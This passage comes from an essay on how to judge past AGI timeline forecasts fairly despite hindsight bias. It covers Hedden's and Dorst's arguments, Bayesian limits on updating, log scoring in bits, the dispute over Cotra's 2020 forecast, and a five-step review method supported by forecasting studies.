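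One reason is that the juror does not have all the evidence. A long-serving railway employee has seen things that no briefing can convey, and a derailment makes it more likely that some of them pointed to danger. This assumes that evidence supports truths more often than falsehoods. Hedden thinks this is hard to deny without becoming a sceptic about everything, but allows exceptions. If a demon were planting misleading evidence, learning that something was true should make us think the evidence had pointed the other way. A milder exception may apply to AI. If companies' demonstrations look equally impressive whether or not the underlying progress is real, the arrival of AGI would not show that the demonstrations had been good evidence.

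The other reason applies even to a judge who has all the old evidence, because people are often unsure what a body of evidence supports. In Hedden's clearest case, someone has a set of true premises and knows that they prove either a claim or its opposite, but the proof is too hard to find. On learning that the claim is true, this person should conclude that the premises prove it.

Most evidence is less clear-cut than that, so Hedden also gives a statistical case. In it, you have data on a chemical and a rare cancer, but you only half remember the formula for calculating the risk. One version of the formula gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, you should become more confident in the version that gave 0.999.

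Forecasters had the same difficulty in 2025, when it was unclear how to weigh falling prices against training that did not carry over to other tasks. The rapid progress of 2026 is some evidence about how to weigh them, but forecasters did not have that evidence in 2025.

Hedden supports this second reason with a short mathematical argument. Most philosophers who have written on this accept that if you learn that your evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than you had thought, you should become more confident in the hypothesis. But if A makes B more probable, then B also makes A more probable, because both mean that A and B occur together more often than they would by chance. So learning that the hypothesis is true should make you more confident that the evidence supported it.

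Hedden argues that even a perfect reasoner has a use for the outcome. She would already have judged correctly what the evidence supports, but she should not be certain that she reasons perfectly. He borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which such a reasoner proves a theorem correctly and then learns that someone put a drug in her coffee. The drug causes subtle errors of logic in 99% of people, who don't notice them. She should doubt her proof, although it is correct. Nobody who reviews AI forecasts is a perfect reasoner anyway, and Hedden holds that hindsight is an appropriate response to that limitation.

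If Hedden is right, some remedies for hindsight bias may do harm. Hiding the outcome from jurors, or making them think of reasons to expect the opposite, could keep them from using information they should use. Hedden concedes that people can shift their judgment too far, or do so to protect their self-esteem.

### How far a judgment may move

Hedden's argument gives the direction of the shift but not its size, and disputes about AI forecasts are usually about size. Suppose a reviewer can't decide whether the evidence from some past year supported a 10% or a 40% chance of AGI by a certain date. The reviewer gives the two readings even odds, so the average is 25%. The date then passes without AGI.

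| | Chance that the evidence supported 10% | Chance that it supported 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| AGI arrived by the date | 20% | 80% | 34% |
| AGI did not arrive | 60% | 40% | 22% |

If AGI arrives, the odds go from even to 4 to 1 in favour of the 40% reading, because arrival was four times as probable on that reading as on the 10% reading. The average then rises to 34%. If AGI does not arrive, the odds go to 3 to 2 in favour of the 10% reading, because non-arrival had a probability of 90% on that reading and 60% on the other. The average then falls to 22%.

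So the reviewer may raise the estimate by nine points if AGI arrives, and must lower it by three if it doesn't. The expected change is zero, because the reviewer gave arrival a 25% chance. Hedden's argument does not support thinking better of the optimists' evidence after each success but never thinking worse of it after a failure.

A reviewer who goes further and claims after the arrival that the evidence had supported 70% needs a reason besides the outcome. In the example, the reviewer had ruled out anything above 40%, so the outcome alone can't raise the estimate past that. The reviewer should be able to name the additional reason, such as a newly found document that the forecasters could have read at the time or a mistake discovered in the original analysis.

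The permitted rise equals the variance of the reviewer's uncertainty divided by the average, and the permitted fall equals the variance divided by one minus the average. Here both readings lie 15 points from the average of 0.25, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. The permitted rise is therefore 0.0225/0.25, or 0.09, and the permitted fall is 0.0225/0.75, or 0.03. A reviewer who is certain what the evidence supported has zero variance and may not change their estimate at all. Someone facing Hedden's unsolved proof, who thinks that the premises support the claim either completely or not at all, should become certain once they learn whether the claim is true.

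The rule applies to Fischhoff's students. There were four possible outcomes, so students who read no ending gave each one 25% on average. Reading an ending raised the estimate for it by 10.8 points. A rational student would have shifted by about that much if they were unsure, by some 16 points either way, what probability the passage supported, which seems reasonable. The estimate for a British victory over the Gurkhas rose much further, from 33.8% to 57.2%. To justify that, a student would have to think the passage might have supported anything from about 6% to 62%. That is a lot of doubt about a 150-word passage, though students who knew nothing of the war might have had it.

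### When it is still a bias

In a 2024 reply to Hedden, the philosopher Mikkel Gerken restates Hedden's main insights as two principles. Gerken argues that psychologists often already recognise these principles, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them, and that there is still ample evidence for both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey wrote in 1988 that an outcome can properly inform a judge about what the actor knew, and they designed their experiments to rule this out. They also point out that when Fischhoff's students guessed how others had answered, those others had read the same passage as the students. The students had no private knowledge to infer, so Hedden's first reason does not apply. His second reason may still apply, because a student could be unsure what the passage supported.

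In the bypass case, neither reason can explain the lower ratings after a death, because the subjects knew the odds and had no hidden evidence to infer. Baron and Hershey consider the possibility that subjects did not believe what they had read about the physician's information, but answer that the lower ratings would still show a bias unless the subjects had a good reason for disbelief.

Kneer and Skoczen later tested this point directly in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, with ten preregistered experiments on 2,043 people. When a story ended in harm, people judged that the harm had been more probable, and so found the person in the story more negligent and more to blame. Kneer and Skoczen used several methods to check that this change in judged probability was a distortion, which many researchers assume without checking.

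I think Hedden has shown that some hindsight is rational, and the experiments show that people use more of it than is rational. A judgment about AI timelines is closer to Hedden's cases than to the bypass operation, so an outcome should be given some weight. But a critic who relies on this has to say how unsure they were before the outcome, which most critics never do.

### Remembering one's own forecast

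Kevin Dorst, another philosopher, applied a similar argument in 2024 to people's memories of their own opinions. Suppose you have to guess how confident Dorst's brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. You might say 60%. If you then learn that Dorst does like broccoli, your guess should rise, perhaps to 80% or 90%, because a brother would probably know.

Dorst thinks that people are in much the same position with their past selves. They are often unsure how confident they were. If they also trust their judgment, they should expect their past confidence to have been higher for things that turned out true. So when they learn that something happened, they should raise their estimate of how likely they had thought it was. This follows mathematically if they are uncertain about their earlier opinion and that opinion is positively correlated with the truth.

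Critics objected that a stated probability is itself the forecaster's opinion, so somebody who said 30% in January 2025 should recall the forecast as 30%. Learning the answers after an exam does not entitle anyone to claim that they knew them during it. People who adjust their old forecasts towards the outcome will overrate their records. Dorst answered that the number a person names is only an estimate of what they really think, and that treating it as exact is a radical idealisation.

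The critics have the stronger argument about published forecasts, because other people read the number and acted on it, whatever its author privately felt. Dorst's conditions support the same conclusion, since they allow no shift when a person is certain of the earlier opinion. Dorst's argument also does not show that people shift by the right amount.

Fischhoff and Beyth found, using forecasts about Nixon's trips, that people misremember even numbers they gave to a researcher. In a more recent study, *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their recorded expectations moved 7.2 points towards the outcome on average. Yet the same people rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards than before. So someone can misremember a forecast in their own favour and still sincerely say that the result surprised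 them.

Dorst's argument is stronger when nobody wrote the forecast down. A person who talked about "short timelines" in 2021 without giving a number was probably more confident than average, and the arrival of AGI in 2028 would be slight further evidence of that confidence. But the reviewer should make that inference independently, using the limits above, and not treat the person's memory as a record.

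### One arrival date, in bits

When forecasters wrote down probabilities, we can compare those probabilities directly. Suppose Emma gave a 10% chance to AGI arriving between 2025 and 2036, and Felix gave it 40%. For now, assume neither gave any probability to earlier years.

If AGI arrives in that period, Felix will have given the outcome four times as much probability as Emma did. Forecasters often measure such advantages in bits, where one bit is a factor of two, so Felix would be ahead by 2 bits. If 2036 ends without AGI, Emma would be ahead by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 bits, because she gave that result 90% and Felix gave it 60%.

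Felix has more to gain than Emma because arrival would be the more surprising result. But if 10% was the right probability, he gains his 2 bits one time in ten and loses 0.6 bits the other nine, so on average he loses about a third of a bit.

A factor of 4 to 1 is also fairly modest. A reviewer who had read both arguments and thought Emma's reading of the evidence four times as likely to be correct as Felix's would, after an arrival, think the two equally likely. The bits compare only the probabilities the two gave, so they would be the same whether Felix got his 40% from a careful model or a guess.

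The years before 2036 already provide a little evidence about whose forecast was better. If Emma and Felix each spread their probability evenly over the twelve years, two years without AGI have put Emma ahead by less than a tenth of a bit. A critic who dismisses Felix in December 2026 because AGI has not come yet is giving that evidence too much weight.

Forecasters who predicted early dates often did so years ago, and any probability they gave to years that have since passed without AGI counts against them. Suppose that in 2020 Felix gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2025, in addition to his 40% for 2025–2036, while Emma gave it a 5% chance of arriving before 2025. AGI had not arrived by the start of 2025. Emma had given that outcome a probability of 95% and Felix 70%, so she is ahead by 0.4 bits.

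Once the years before 2025 are ruled out, the probability Felix gives to AGI arriving in 2025–2036 rises to 57%, while Emma's is still only about 11%. If AGI then arrives, Felix gains 2.4 bits on Emma. He had already lost 0.4 bits because AGI did not arrive before 2025, so he finishes 2 bits ahead, as in the simple case. A reviewer who starts counting in 2025 leaves out that loss. The omission would matter more for Gina, who in 2020 gave 70% to the years before 2025 and 15% to 2025–2036. She would finish only 0.6 bits ahead of Emma, even though her friends would remember her as having always said that AGI was close.

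### The dispute over Cotra's forecast

The figures of 10% and 40% come from a real argument. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, later cited the organisation's "doctrine" of AGI in 2050 as an example of a view that had aged badly.

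In early 2025 an AI safety researcher, who disclosed being a friend of Cotra's, replied on a forum that Yudkowsky was claiming too much credit. Cotra had given about a 15% chance to AGI before 2036, with little of it in the first few years, so she might have given 10% to the years from 2025 to 2036. Few groups at the time would have given far more, though some might have said 40%. If AGI arrived by 2036, those groups would have outperformed her by a couple of bits. The researcher added that some people with short timelines had put a lot of probability on AGI before 2025, which would reduce their lead, and that AGI might still not arrive by 2036.

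Another commenter checked the chart in Cotra's report and found a 7.7% probability that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, and 17.4% by 2036. Those figures make the friend's estimate look about right, although building the model would take longer.

The event being forecast matters as well as the date. Cotra was forecasting AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which she took to mean economic growth of 20% to 30% a year if people used the AI wherever it was profitable. AGI is an easier milestone and might arrive some years earlier, so a reviewer who scores her forecast by the arrival of AGI should allow for the difference.

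The argument resumed in late 2025, in a forum discussion titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One commenter doubted that Cotra's timelines had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he had written that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. The commenter calculated that the child would reach kindergarten in about September 2028, and read that date as a median. Yudkowsky replied that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. He had told Cotra that her premises were false and that, if she insisted on a direction for the error, her timelines were too long.

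This is a reasonable position, but it limits the credit Yudkowsky can claim, because nobody can score "I don't know". "Too long" is a forecast of direction. If AGI arrives in 2032, that forecast will have been correct, but so will the same complaint from everybody who expected AGI in 2025 or 2045. To give him more credit than that, a reviewer would have to reconstruct his probabilities from a bet and a grim joke, and knowing the outcome could easily affect the reconstruction.

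The same commenter pointed out that forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Several prominent people and companies had named dates around 2027. If those dates turned out to be much too early, as the commenter expected at the time, Cotra would deserve credit for pushing back against them.

### Why medians exaggerate disagreement

Cotra's friend observed more generally that disagreements about timelines look more extreme when people compare medians than when they compare probabilities for a particular date. Someone with a median of 2050 may well have given a substantial chance to AGI by 2036, even though "AGI in 2050" and "AGI in 2030" sound like incompatible beliefs.

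Another participant compared Cotra's median with a life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about another 30 years, to 2020, and about 5% of such women died by 2005. A death in 2005 would not refute the life table, because a life expectancy of 30 years does not mean that every such woman will die in 2020.

The median moves so easily because long timelines put little probability on any single year. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2050 and gives about 1% to each year around it. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from before 2050 to well after 2060 shifts the median by ten years. If AGI then arrives before 2050, the change lowers the forecaster's log score by only about a third of a bit, because the probability of that result fell from 50% to 40%.

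Cotra's report also contained a conservative and an aggressive case. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* presents both alongside her best guess, and one can work out how each would perform against it once 2036 has passed.

| Case | Median | Chance by 2036 | If transformative AI comes by 2036 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2090 | 2% | 3.2 bits behind | 0.3 bits ahead |
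| Best guess | 2050 | 18% | level | level |
| Aggressive | 2040 | 45% | 1.3 bits ahead | 0.6 bits behind |

The conservative median is 40 years later than the best guess, but if 2036 passes without transformative AI, the conservative case would gain only 0.3 bits. The aggressive median is only ten years earlier than the best guess, but the aggressive case would lose twice as much. The gap between two medians can therefore understate or overstate a disagreement. To measure how much an outcome separates two forecasters, a reviewer needs the probability that each gave to that outcome.

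### One event and many

Suppose the right probability for AGI between 2025 and 2036 was 40%, so Felix was correct and Emma was too low. There is still a 60% chance that AGI does not arrive, in which case Emma scores better. So even when one forecaster is exactly right, a single outcome will often give the other a better score.

A long series of outcomes is far more informative. Suppose Emma's method gives 10% and Felix's gives 40% on each of 20 independent questions. If 40% is right, Felix gains an average of 0.45 bits per question on Emma, which puts him about 9 bits ahead after 20 questions, or 500 to 1. If 10% is right, Emma gains an average of 0.33 bits per question and finishes about 6.5 bits ahead, or 90 to 1. Luck affects any particular run, but it would rarely hide a difference that large. Hedden's remark that track records matter is most persuasive here, as is Baron and Hershey's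 second use of outcomes, learning from repeated draws.

A resolved question from the 2025 discussion shows roughly how much evidence one outcome can provide. Yudkowsky had put at least 16% on AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had put 8% on it. AI reached that standard in 2025, which puts Yudkowsky ahead by one bit.

 

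Low probabilities need special care because small errors in them change the score a lot. Yudkowsky recalled superforecasters giving that result a 1% chance, which would put him 4 bits ahead of them. Another commenter found what seemed to be the forecast in question, where the superforecasters had given it at least 5%, which would cut his lead to 1.7 bits or less.

This arithmetic works only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI seldom are. In 2026 mathematics scores, coding ability and company revenues all rose together, and a forecaster who expected fast progress in one of them usually expected it in the others. In the extreme case, the answers to 20 questions all depend entirely on whether progress speeds up. If it does, a reviewer who treats the questions as independent will put Felix 40 bits ahead, a factor of about a trillion. But the reviewer has counted one event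 20 times, and Felix should be only 2 bits ahead.

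## How to judge an update by the evidence of its time

Suppose that in June 2025 a forecaster named Hana raised her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 from 10% to 60% because a new AI model had doubled the best score on a test of long programming jobs. Her colleague Ivan also started at 10%, saw the same result and kept his estimate the same. A reviewer can use five steps to judge whether either of them reacted sensibly. The order matters because a reviewer who knows the outcome should settle the early steps before seeing what verdict they lead to.

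### Step 1: Recover the forecast as stated

The reviewer starts with what Hana forecast, including her whole distribution if she published one, what she meant by AGI, and any conditions she attached. She may have given one number in a podcast and another in a spreadsheet. It is usually best to compare the most detailed version from before the change with an equally detailed one from after it.

The typical mistake is to compare answers to different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. How far the researchers seem to have updated therefore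 depends heavily on which question is used. Even with a single definition, the framing of the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, so someone who told one interviewer 2047 and another 2035 may not have changed their mind.

Conditions can cause the same confusion. Suppose Hana's 60% was conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. If she gave a slowdown a 25% chance, and AGI by 2035 only a 10% chance in that case, her overall probability was about 48%. If her earlier 10% had no such condition, part of the apparent jump comes from adding the condition. And if governments do slow AI development in 2028, the arrival date will not test her 60%. For the rest of this example, assume that neither of her numbers had a condition.

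### Step 2: List the evidence, with dates

Next, the reviewer lists the evidence that existed in June 2025 and marks each item as public, private, or something Hana could have found with reasonable effort. The reviewer has to decide how much effort is reasonable. A team that spends a year advising a government should have read more than someone who writes a blog post in an evening. The reviewer should set this standard before looking for things Hana missed.

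Searching for evidence by date works better than searching by topic. A reviewer who knows that a chip shortage slowed AI progress, and searches for that topic, will find an obscure warning about chips from 2024 and blame the forecaster for not having read it. To search by date, the reviewer can go through what the main laboratories, journals and forecasting groups published in the months before the update, and list everything, including items that now look irrelevant.

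The list should also record the evidence as it looked at the time, including figures that turned out to be wrong. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would have cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so some people argued that the growth had to stop, and that an "AI winter" would follow unless AGI came first. Later estimates put the doubling time at six to ten months, so the growth could last much longer. Anyone who held long timelines for this reason in 2019 was using a published figure from a leading laboratory. A reviewer who puts the later estimate on the list for 2019 blames them for ignoring something they couldn't have known.

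The reviewer lists private evidence they can't see as unknown and notes that the verdict depends on it. Evidence can also be missing for crowd forecasts. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes them for often coming without primary sources, models or base rates. When a crowd's median moves by two years, a reviewer can ask whether that month's news justified the move, but can't tell whether the news caused it.

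### Step 3: Ask how probable the evidence was either way

For each important piece of evidence, the reviewer then estimates how likely it was if AGI would arrive by 2035, and how likely it was if AGI would arrive later or never. The first probability divided by the second is the Bayes factor. Suppose the reviewer thinks the jump in the programming score had a 60% chance of happening by June 2025 if AGI was coming by 2035, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The Bayes factor is then 3.

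People often ask how likely the evidence would be if AGI were near, or how likely it would be if AGI were far away, but not both. If a fluent demonstration would be 90% likely in the first case and 75% likely in the second, the Bayes factor is only 1.2, and the demonstration should hardly change anyone's timeline.

How Hana came across the result also matters. Suppose she was following 20 independent tests and wrote about the one that jumped. If each test had a 20% chance of jumping even if AGI is far away, there was a 99% chance that at least one would. Knowing only that one of the tests jumped is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, so the reviewer should find out how many of the 20 did.

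At this step, the reviewer has to decide what "later or never" stands for. A world where AGI arrives in 2037 would look much the same in 2025 as a world where it arrives in 2034. If most of Hana's remaining probability was on the years just after 2035, the programming result would be about as likely whether AGI arrived by 2035 or later, and the factor should be close to 1. If most of it was on "after 2080 or never", the factor could be much larger. The reviewer should use Hana's own distribution here if she published it, which is one more reason to recover it in step 1.

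### Step 4: Compare the update made with the update warranted

Multiplying the starting odds by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. So if the reviewer's factor is right, the programming result warranted a move from 10% to 25%.

Hana moved to 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. To get there from odds of 1 to 9, she needed a Bayes factor of 13.5. She has to defend that number, and she could do so in several ways.

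She could argue that the result was much more surprising than the reviewer thinks. To justify her update, the result must have had at most a 7.4% chance of happening if AGI doesn't come by 2035, even if it was certain to happen if AGI does. The reviewer can check this figure against what people with long timelines were predicting before June 2025. If several of them expected a jump like that within the year, 7.4% is too low.

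She could also point to other evidence. A second, independent set of results with a factor of 4.5 would be enough, since 3 times 4.5 is 13.5. Or she could admit that her original 10% was too low. Someone who starts at 33% and sees evidence with a factor of 3 arrives at about 60%. The reviewer should then judge her two forecasts separately, because the new one may be fine even though the old one was a mistake.

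Ivan stayed at 10%, which implies a factor of 1, and he has to defend that factor too. He could do so by showing that he had expected the jump whether or not AGI was close, preferably with something he wrote before it happened.

The typical mistake in this step is to judge the new forecast and overlook the change from the old one. A reviewer whose own forecast was already 50% will find Hana's 60% sensible, and may not notice that she based the change on one test score.

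Reviewers will disagree about the Bayes factor, and small disagreements about the inputs have large effects on the answer:

| Reviewer | Chance of the result if AGI comes by 2035 | Chance if it comes later or never | Bayes factor | Warranted forecast, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 16% |
| Middling | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Bold | 70% | 10% | 7 | 44% |

All three reviewers are being reasonable. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If Hana had moved to 40%, the right verdict would be that competent reviewers disagree. But 60% is outside the reviewers' range, so all three can say she moved too far on the evidence she gave. They can also agree that Ivan moved too little, though the cautious reviewer would put his error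 at only six percentage points.

Reviewers can test whether they believe in a large factor by asking what a forecaster should have concluded if the score hadn't jumped. If a jump had a 70% chance in one world and a 10% chance in the other, then no jump had chances of 30% and 90%. A reviewer who would raise 10% to 44% after a jump must therefore accept that a forecaster should have gone down to under 4% without one. A reviewer who doesn't accept that should choose a smaller factor.

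Getting the probabilities before the event is better still. Tetlock asked political experts in advance how likely certain events were if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was. He could then calculate how far they should change their views. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, changed their views by about 59% of the prescribed amount, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, by about 19%. Reviewers of AI timelines seldom have numbers like these, but they can look for statements of the form "if this happens by 2027, I will change my mind".

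### When a forecaster deferred to others or changed a model

Some updates respond to another person's change of mind rather than to new data. Suppose Hana changed her AGI date because a forecaster she respects had changed theirs. The forecaster's change is then her evidence, and the reviewer can ask how probable it was if AGI was near and how probable it was if AGI was far. It is more informative if the forecaster has a good track record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, note that forecasters who have been accurate tend to stay accurate, at least on geopolitical questions. So it was reasonable for Hana to follow someone with a good record, but it would have been much less reasonable to follow someone just because their date had been in the news.

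Five respected forecasters might each change their timelines after reading the same report. If Hana multiplies her odds by 3 for each forecaster, she multiplies them by 243 in total, and her probability rises from 10% to 96%. She should instead count the report about once, and add a little because five people agreed on what it meant. If the report later turns out to contain a mistake that only the people who wrote it could have found, they deserve more of the blame than she does.

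Other updates come from changing a model, such as when a forecaster finds a bug or replaces an assumption about how fast algorithms improve. A Bayes factor is the wrong tool for judging this part of the update, because it comes from a better understanding of the old evidence rather than from new evidence.

The reviewer can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new data by running the old data through the new model. Suppose the old model with the old data gave a median of 2044, the new model with the old data gives 2036, and the new model with the new data gives 2033. The change of model then accounts for eight of the eleven years, and the new data for three. Running the new data through the old model is also worthwhile, since the split can depend on which change is made first. The reviewer applies steps 3 and 4 to the three years from the new data, as usual.

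For the other eight, the reviewer asks whether the old assumption was defensible when the forecaster made it, whether the forecaster could have found the problem sooner, and whether they looked equally hard for errors that would have pushed the date the other way. People tend to look for errors when an answer seems wrong and stop when it seems right, so every correction can be accurate and the overall result still biased. The forecaster deserves credit for fixing a real error, although the error counts against the earlier forecast.

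### Step 5: Hide the result, or reverse it

Knowledge of the outcome may still have influenced the reviewer's verdict. Expert reviewers in other fields are susceptible to this bias. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises a study in which experienced anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases and a matching version of each that differed only in how badly the patient was harmed. They were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the harm was severe.

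Scientists also judge methods partly by results when they review papers. In an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers for two medical journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for methods.

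The strongest remedy is a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome. Somebody else prepares a file with Hana's reasoning and the dated evidence from step 2, and removes her name and, ideally, her new probability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) had about 11 trained people rate each piece of forecasters' written reasoning without seeing the author or the forecast. They then corrected for harsh and lenient raters. A reviewer of Hana's update could read the file, write down how far the evidence should move someone from 10%, and only then see that she went to 60%.

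Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends that a hospital screener give the reviewing physician specific questions about the care, so that the physician focuses on those more than on what happened to the patient. For a timeline update, the screener might ask, "Did the forecaster consider whether the test resembled real programming work?" Some questions can reveal the outcome, as "Did the forecaster consider a shortage of chips?" suggests that there was one. The outcome is harder to guess if the screener also includes questions that would matter had the opposite happened.

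Unfortunately, almost everyone able to assess AI evidence from 2025 also knows what happened in 2026. People from neighbouring fields may know less about it. An AI model whose training data end before June 2025 would contain no information about the result, but someone would first have to check that its assessments of such evidence are sensible.

If blinding is impossible, the reviewer can write the verdict again for the opposite outcome. Suppose AI advanced quickly after Hana's update, and the reviewer wrote that she "saw early how much the programming result meant". If progress had stalled, the reviewer might have written that she "staked fifty points on a single test", though her decision was the same. A verdict that holds for either outcome would be that she updated more than one test score could justify and gave no other reason.

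The common mistake is to do this in one's head and conclude "I would have said the same". Fischhoff's students were just as confident that knowing the outcome had not affected them. The reviewer should write out both versions in full. Any remaining difference between them should be no larger than the modest shift an outcome can justify.

### What a reviewer can see without the outcome

Besides the size of the update, a reviewer can check whether the forecaster used base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and whether they stated their assumptions and tested how much the answer depends on them. A reviewer can also check whether the forecaster answered objections and has ever changed their forecast in the other direction. Researchers have tested only some of these habits against accuracy, though all of them sound like good practice.

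Base rates have the best support. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyse the explanations people gave for their forecasts in tournaments run for the US intelligence community. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim behaves when he feels ignored, and another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Forecasters who habitually used base rates, as the second one did, tended to be more accurate. The correlation was .18 in a group of 485 online workers and .32 in a larger tournament with 69,263 explanations. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

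Answering objections has similar support. The software also scored how far each explanation dealt with competing points of view and how far it added reasons for one side, which Karvetski and colleagues describe as more "howevers" and more "moreovers". Among the online workers, the score for competing views had a correlation of .20 with accuracy. The score for one-sided reasons had a correlation of .11, which was no higher than the correlation for word count.

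*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which less than an hour of training improved forecasting accuracy by 6% to 11%. The training began with base rates but also covered many other topics, so the experiment doesn't show which part helped.

None of these studies tested stated assumptions or sensitivity analysis, but both are valuable because they let other people check the work. If halving one growth rate moves a forecaster's median by 15 years, a reviewer knows to check that rate. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to do such checks routinely for the influential models of AI timelines, as people already do for climate models.

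Changes in both directions are weaker evidence of good updating than they seem. Someone who has moved earlier six times in a row may be repeatedly underreacting to the same trend. But a rational forecaster can also move in one direction several times, because the more likely direction can be predictable even though the expected change is always zero. With the middling reviewer's numbers, a forecaster at 10% had a 24% chance of rising to 25% and a 76% chance of falling to about 5%. Several moves in one direction are a reason to look at the individual updates, but they prove little by themselves.

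### Small steps

A reviewer might also wonder whether a jump from 10% to 60% is a bad sign in itself. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who answered up to 481 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. It used how often and how far each person updated on one half of the questions to predict their accuracy on the other half. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible answer. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

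| | Small updates | Large updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Infrequent | 0.39 | 0.43 |

People who made frequent, small updates did best by a wide margin. The average update across the whole group was 20 percentage points. "Superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, later averaged 11 points and updated much more often, though by then they were also working in teams. People who often re-entered the same forecast did slightly worse than others.

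About 65% of the forecasters studied by Atanasov and colleagues would have done better with larger updates. The researchers recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if all their updates had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates by up to 30% made the scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made the scores very slightly better. The people who moved in small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. The frequent updaters started no better than anyone else and improved as they went.

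So Hana's 50-point jump is weak evidence that her original 10% was badly thought out. It doesn't show that she should have moved less in June 2025, because that depends on the evidence, which is assessed in step 4. Updating style is also less informative when the reviewer knows the forecaster's track record. When Atanasov and colleagues accounted for forecasters' past accuracy, the size and frequency of the forecasters' updates still helped predict future accuracy, but much less.

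### Rewarding the process or the result

If outcomes mislead reviewers, it seems forecasters should answer for their reasoning rather than their results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) support this in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, where they point out that governments blame intelligence agencies for failing to predict events that may be unpredictable, and that the agencies respond more with symbolic gestures than with real reform.

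Chang and colleagues tested the alternative in a ten-month tournament with 1,850 people and 137 questions. Everyone received the same training and was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The organisers judged one group only on accuracy, another only on process, and a third, hybrid group on both equally. Half of the process score came from the anonymous ratings described above. The other half came from following practices that accurate forecasters had used in the three previous years, such as updating often and linking to sources.

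The process group did worst. When the forecasts within each group were averaged, the Brier score was 0.33 for the process group, 0.30 for the hybrid group and 0.28 for the accuracy group. The gap widened during the season, perhaps because people who answered for results were freer to drop methods that weren't working. Among individuals, the difference between the process and accuracy groups was small, and on another measure of error it was not statistically significant. In a separate and less well-matched comparison, people who answered to nobody scored 0.41, against 0.28 for those who answered for accuracy.

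In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended methods more were more accurate. But the group with the strongest incentive to use these methods did worst, so rewarding their use did not produce better forecasts.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to ignore outcomes completely. But the experiment was about how to motivate forecasters during a season with plenty of feedback, not whether a reviewer should grade a single old forecast by its result, and one result is still mostly noise.

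### From next year's questions to AGI

The tournament questions were quite unlike the question of when AGI will arrive. Half of the questions Atanasov and colleagues used were open for less than about three months. Forecasters in the accuracy group of the 2014–2015 tournament got a new score about three times a month, so they could learn which of their habits worked. Chang and colleagues think their results apply best to forecasts one to two years ahead. AGI forecasters have neither regular scores nor a count of earlier cases like the record of North Korean launches. They have to decide whether AGI is more like the Industrial Revolution or like earlier promises of AI, and that choice can determine most of the answer.

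The kind of news may also differ. Atanasov and colleagues warn that small updates may not be a good sign in fields where information arrives in a few large pieces, as it does with clinical trials. News about AI can also arrive this way, through major releases. But they also suggest that updating patterns could be most useful for questions that resolve far in the future, including those about disruptive technologies, because nobody can measure accuracy on them yet. Their suggestion is plausible, but their data don't test it.

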